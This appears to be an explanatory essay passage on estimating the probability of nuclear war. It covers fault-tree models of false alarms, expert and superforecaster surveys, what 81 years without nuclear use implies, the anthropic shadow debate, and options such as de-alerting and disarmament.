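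*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the risk from only one cause, an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to happen together for a false warning to end in a launch. It takes its alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983, which show between 43 and 255 minor alerts a year and, in each year, either none or two serious enough for a higher-level conference.

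The median estimate of the yearly risk is 0.9% and the mean is 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

The weakest step is estimating the leader's decision. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had reached a leader in this way, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and even that case is disputed. For events that have never happened, they start by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjust for the record. After one alarm and no launch, this gives an average launch probability of one in three. Few people who have studied these leaders would put it so high. Barrett and colleagues accept that their method is better at giving a range than a single best figure.

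In surveys, people are asked to weigh all the causes together. In 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 security experts for the probability of a nuclear attack, including one by terrorists, anywhere in the world in the next ten years. The median answer was 20%, but answers ranged from 0 to 100%.

The largest survey of experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster 1%, and a sample of the American public 10%. The typical expert or superforecaster spent about nine hours on the study's two surveys and wrote thousands of words of explanation. Most were from the United States, Western Europe or South Asia, so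 the survey is weak evidence of how Russian or Chinese experts see the danger. Superforecasters have mostly shown their skill on questions settled within months rather than decades.

The table converts these estimates and those from the 2022 forecasting tournament into rough annual risks. The last column shows the cumulative risk if each annual risk stayed constant.

| Source | Event | Annual risk | Chance in a century |
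|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% | 89% |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | 1% | 63% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war from a false alarm | 0.9% | 60% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 22% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Death of a tenth of humanity | 0.11% | 10% |
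| 2022 tournament, experts | Human extinction by nuclear war | 0.007% | 0.7% |

These figures describe different events, so a 1% risk of nuclear war is not a 1% risk of extinction. The experts' estimates for extinction are more than a hundred times lower than Hellman's estimate for a major war. In a survey by Bormann (2025), the median estimate among 210 social scientists was a 15% chance of war between Russia and an EU country, but such a war could end without anyone using a nuclear weapon.

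The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Barrett and colleagues' median for false alarms alone is more than three times the surveyed experts' figure for all causes combined. Both could be right only if most wars started by false alarms killed fewer than 10 million people. That seems unlikely if the first launch was meant as retaliation for an all-out attack.

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) found that experts disagree even more when they estimate one step at a time. In workshops, 36 experts considered imaginary crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. They estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next. The stages included, in order, 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert, a first nuclear explosion and an attack on an American state. Multiplying these chances magnifies small differences. Someone who puts each of five steps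 at 10% gets a total of 1 in 100,000, while someone who puts each at 1% gets 1 in 10 billion.

Estimates of the chance that one crisis involving China would lead to all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, all-out war would be expected after about 11 seconds by one expert's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Nuclear specialists were no more or less pessimistic than skilled forecasters. Some of the disagreement is meaningless, because nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion. Even so, the median of such estimates can look much more precise than it is.

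Leaders use numbers like these anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies warned in autumn 2022 of a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The warning apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to deter Moscow. Scouras thinks very uncertain estimates can still help, because they undermine the belief that the risk is known to be low.

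### What 81 years without nuclear war show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is good evidence against a very high annual risk, but it doesn't help much in telling low risks apart. If the annual risk had been constant, the chance of getting through 81 years without such use would have been as follows.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
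| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Statisticians often reject an estimate of a risk if it implies that what happened had less than a 5% chance of happening. By this test, the highest yearly risk that can't be rejected after n years without an event is about 3/n. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war, so the limit is about 3.7% a year. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

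Given the record so far, someone who began by thinking that yearly risks of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should now consider 0.1% about twice as likely. That is a reason for some optimism, but not nearly enough to treat deterrence as proven. Rendall criticizes Kenneth Waltz and the historian Lawrence Freedman for taking the absence of nuclear war as a sign that deterrence is reliable. The long peace between great powers is no clearer as evidence, because great-power wars have come about twice a century in modern times, and at that rate an 81-year gap would happen by chance about one time in five.

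The calculation treats each year as a separate trial with the same risk, though October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, was more dangerous than most. Near misses give more evidence about the risk, but only if people can agree on how close each one came to catastrophe.

### Would anyone be left to record a catastrophe?

Learning from survival may have a deeper problem, because people who ask about the risk will always find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. If a past war had killed everyone, nobody would now be calculating its probability. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), named for the histories that nobody could be alive to see, concludes that people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy their observers.

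Looking back at history might mislead people about how often severe crises occur. Suppose a severe crisis comes in 10% of decades and half of these crises end humanity. People in the surviving worlds would on average find a crisis in only about 5% of past decades, because many of the worlds with more crises would have nobody left to look.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this effect but argues that another cancels it, because humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk is low. If 1,000 worlds had a 0.1% annual risk of extinction and another 1,000 had a 3% risk, about 922 of the first group and 85 of the second would still have people after 81 years. Everyone alive would see a past without extinction, but 92% of the surviving worlds would be low-risk. A survivor who knew only this should think their own world was probably low-risk.

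Thomas compares two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher looks only for people who have reached 100, their age is little evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians anyway. But if the researcher picks ten young people at random and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence that the diet helps people live longer. The dispute is about which study resembles humanity's position. Ćirković and colleagues treat survivors like the centenarians in the first study, guaranteed to be there whatever the risk. Thomas thinks it was uncertain that observers would exist later, so their existence is evidence about the risk.

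Thomas's view seems better, because a high risk would have made us less likely to be here today. This argument depends on treating one's own existence as something that might not have happened, which some philosophers find suspicious. Even if Thomas is right, 81 years is a short record, so humanity's survival still allows for a considerable risk.

For nuclear war, the dispute matters less than it seems. A war that killed 10 million people would leave about 799 of every 800 people alive, and even the worst famine estimates leave around a billion survivors, who would know that the war had happened. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence about the risk, and the shadow can hide only the small part of the risk that comes from wars that would have ended humanity.

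### Ways to buy time

Some measures could reduce the risk without getting rid of the weapons. In Barrett and colleagues' model, if the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the median risk from false alarms would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each country secretly took its forces off alert half the time, the risk would fall to 0.5%. The other side could not exploit this as long as it never knew when the forces were off alert.

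The experts in Williams and colleagues' survey thought six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Their favourites were a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and regular reviews of each country's safeguards against accidents. They expected the network to cut the risk by a quarter, but gave it only a 15% chance of adoption. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a notice for a Harvard seminar on the survey, respondents considered a no-first-use policy and an end to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons less important.

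Halving the annual risk of war from the experts' estimate of 0.25% to 0.125% would mean that war became more likely than not after about 550 years instead of 280, if nothing else changed. That would leave much more time to find a better solution, but the risk would still compound.

### Disarmament and international control

Abolishing nuclear weapons is the most direct way to end the danger. The United States proposed something close to this in 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the system was in place, and wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons first. Neither country was willing to give up its protection first.

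Rendall thinks disarmament would still be feasible under an international government with the power to enforce it. States reject such a government because they value their sovereignty more. They also have reason to fear it, since a government strong enough to disarm the United States, Russia and China could become a tyranny, and rival groups might fight to control it.

Without effective enforcement, a disarmed world could be unstable. People would still know how to make a bomb. A country that had hidden a few bombs would have no nuclear-armed rival to deter it, and a crisis could set off a race to rearm. As in a race to put missiles back on alert, finishing first would bring an advantage. South Africa gave up its small arsenal around 1990 without setting off such a race, but it had no nuclear-armed enemy. Scouras calls complete abolition an "untested" gamble and prefers slow, limited reductions,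 but also warns that making nuclear war less destructive might make it more likely.

Giving up nuclear weapons might also lead to more conventional war. In 2018 the US Defense Department published a graph suggesting that far fewer people had died in wars since nuclear weapons appeared. Scouras and two colleagues found that they could not reproduce it and that its uneven time periods were misleading. In their corrected version, deaths from war since 1945, as a share of the world's population, are similar to those in many earlier periods. Quiet periods have also often followed major wars. Neither graph shows whether nuclear weapons saved lives.

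Whether abolishing nuclear weapons would save lives depends heavily on the estimates used, as an invented example shows. Suppose abolition raised the annual risk of a great-power conventional war from 0.2% to 1%, and such a war killed 50 million people. That would add 400,000 expected deaths a year. If the nuclear war it prevented would have killed 500 million people, abolition would prevent 1.25 million expected deaths a year at the experts' annual risk of 0.25%. At the superforecasters' 0.05%, it would prevent only 250,000, fewer than it caused. But if the nuclear war would have killed 2 billion people through famine, abolition would prevent more deaths than it caused even at the lower risk.

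That example assumes that countries stay disarmed while they fight. If a quarter of the conventional wars led countries to rearm and use nuclear weapons, the annual risk of nuclear war would be 0.25%, no lower than the experts' figure for a nuclear catastrophe today. Such a war would probably involve far fewer weapons, which would be a large improvement, but the risk would still compound each year.

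Better relations between countries could reduce the risk of conventional and nuclear war at the same time. Rendall wants governments to fund research into stable peace, in which countries no longer expect to fight each other, as in Western Europe today. Agreements among great powers may not last long enough. The Concert of Europe, their system for managing disputes after Napoleon's defeat, broke down after about 40 years in the Crimean War. Rendall has more hope for the peace between established democracies, though scholars still disagree about its cause. Britain and France fought each other for centuries and could now destroy each other's largest cities within an hour, but neither plans for war with the other.
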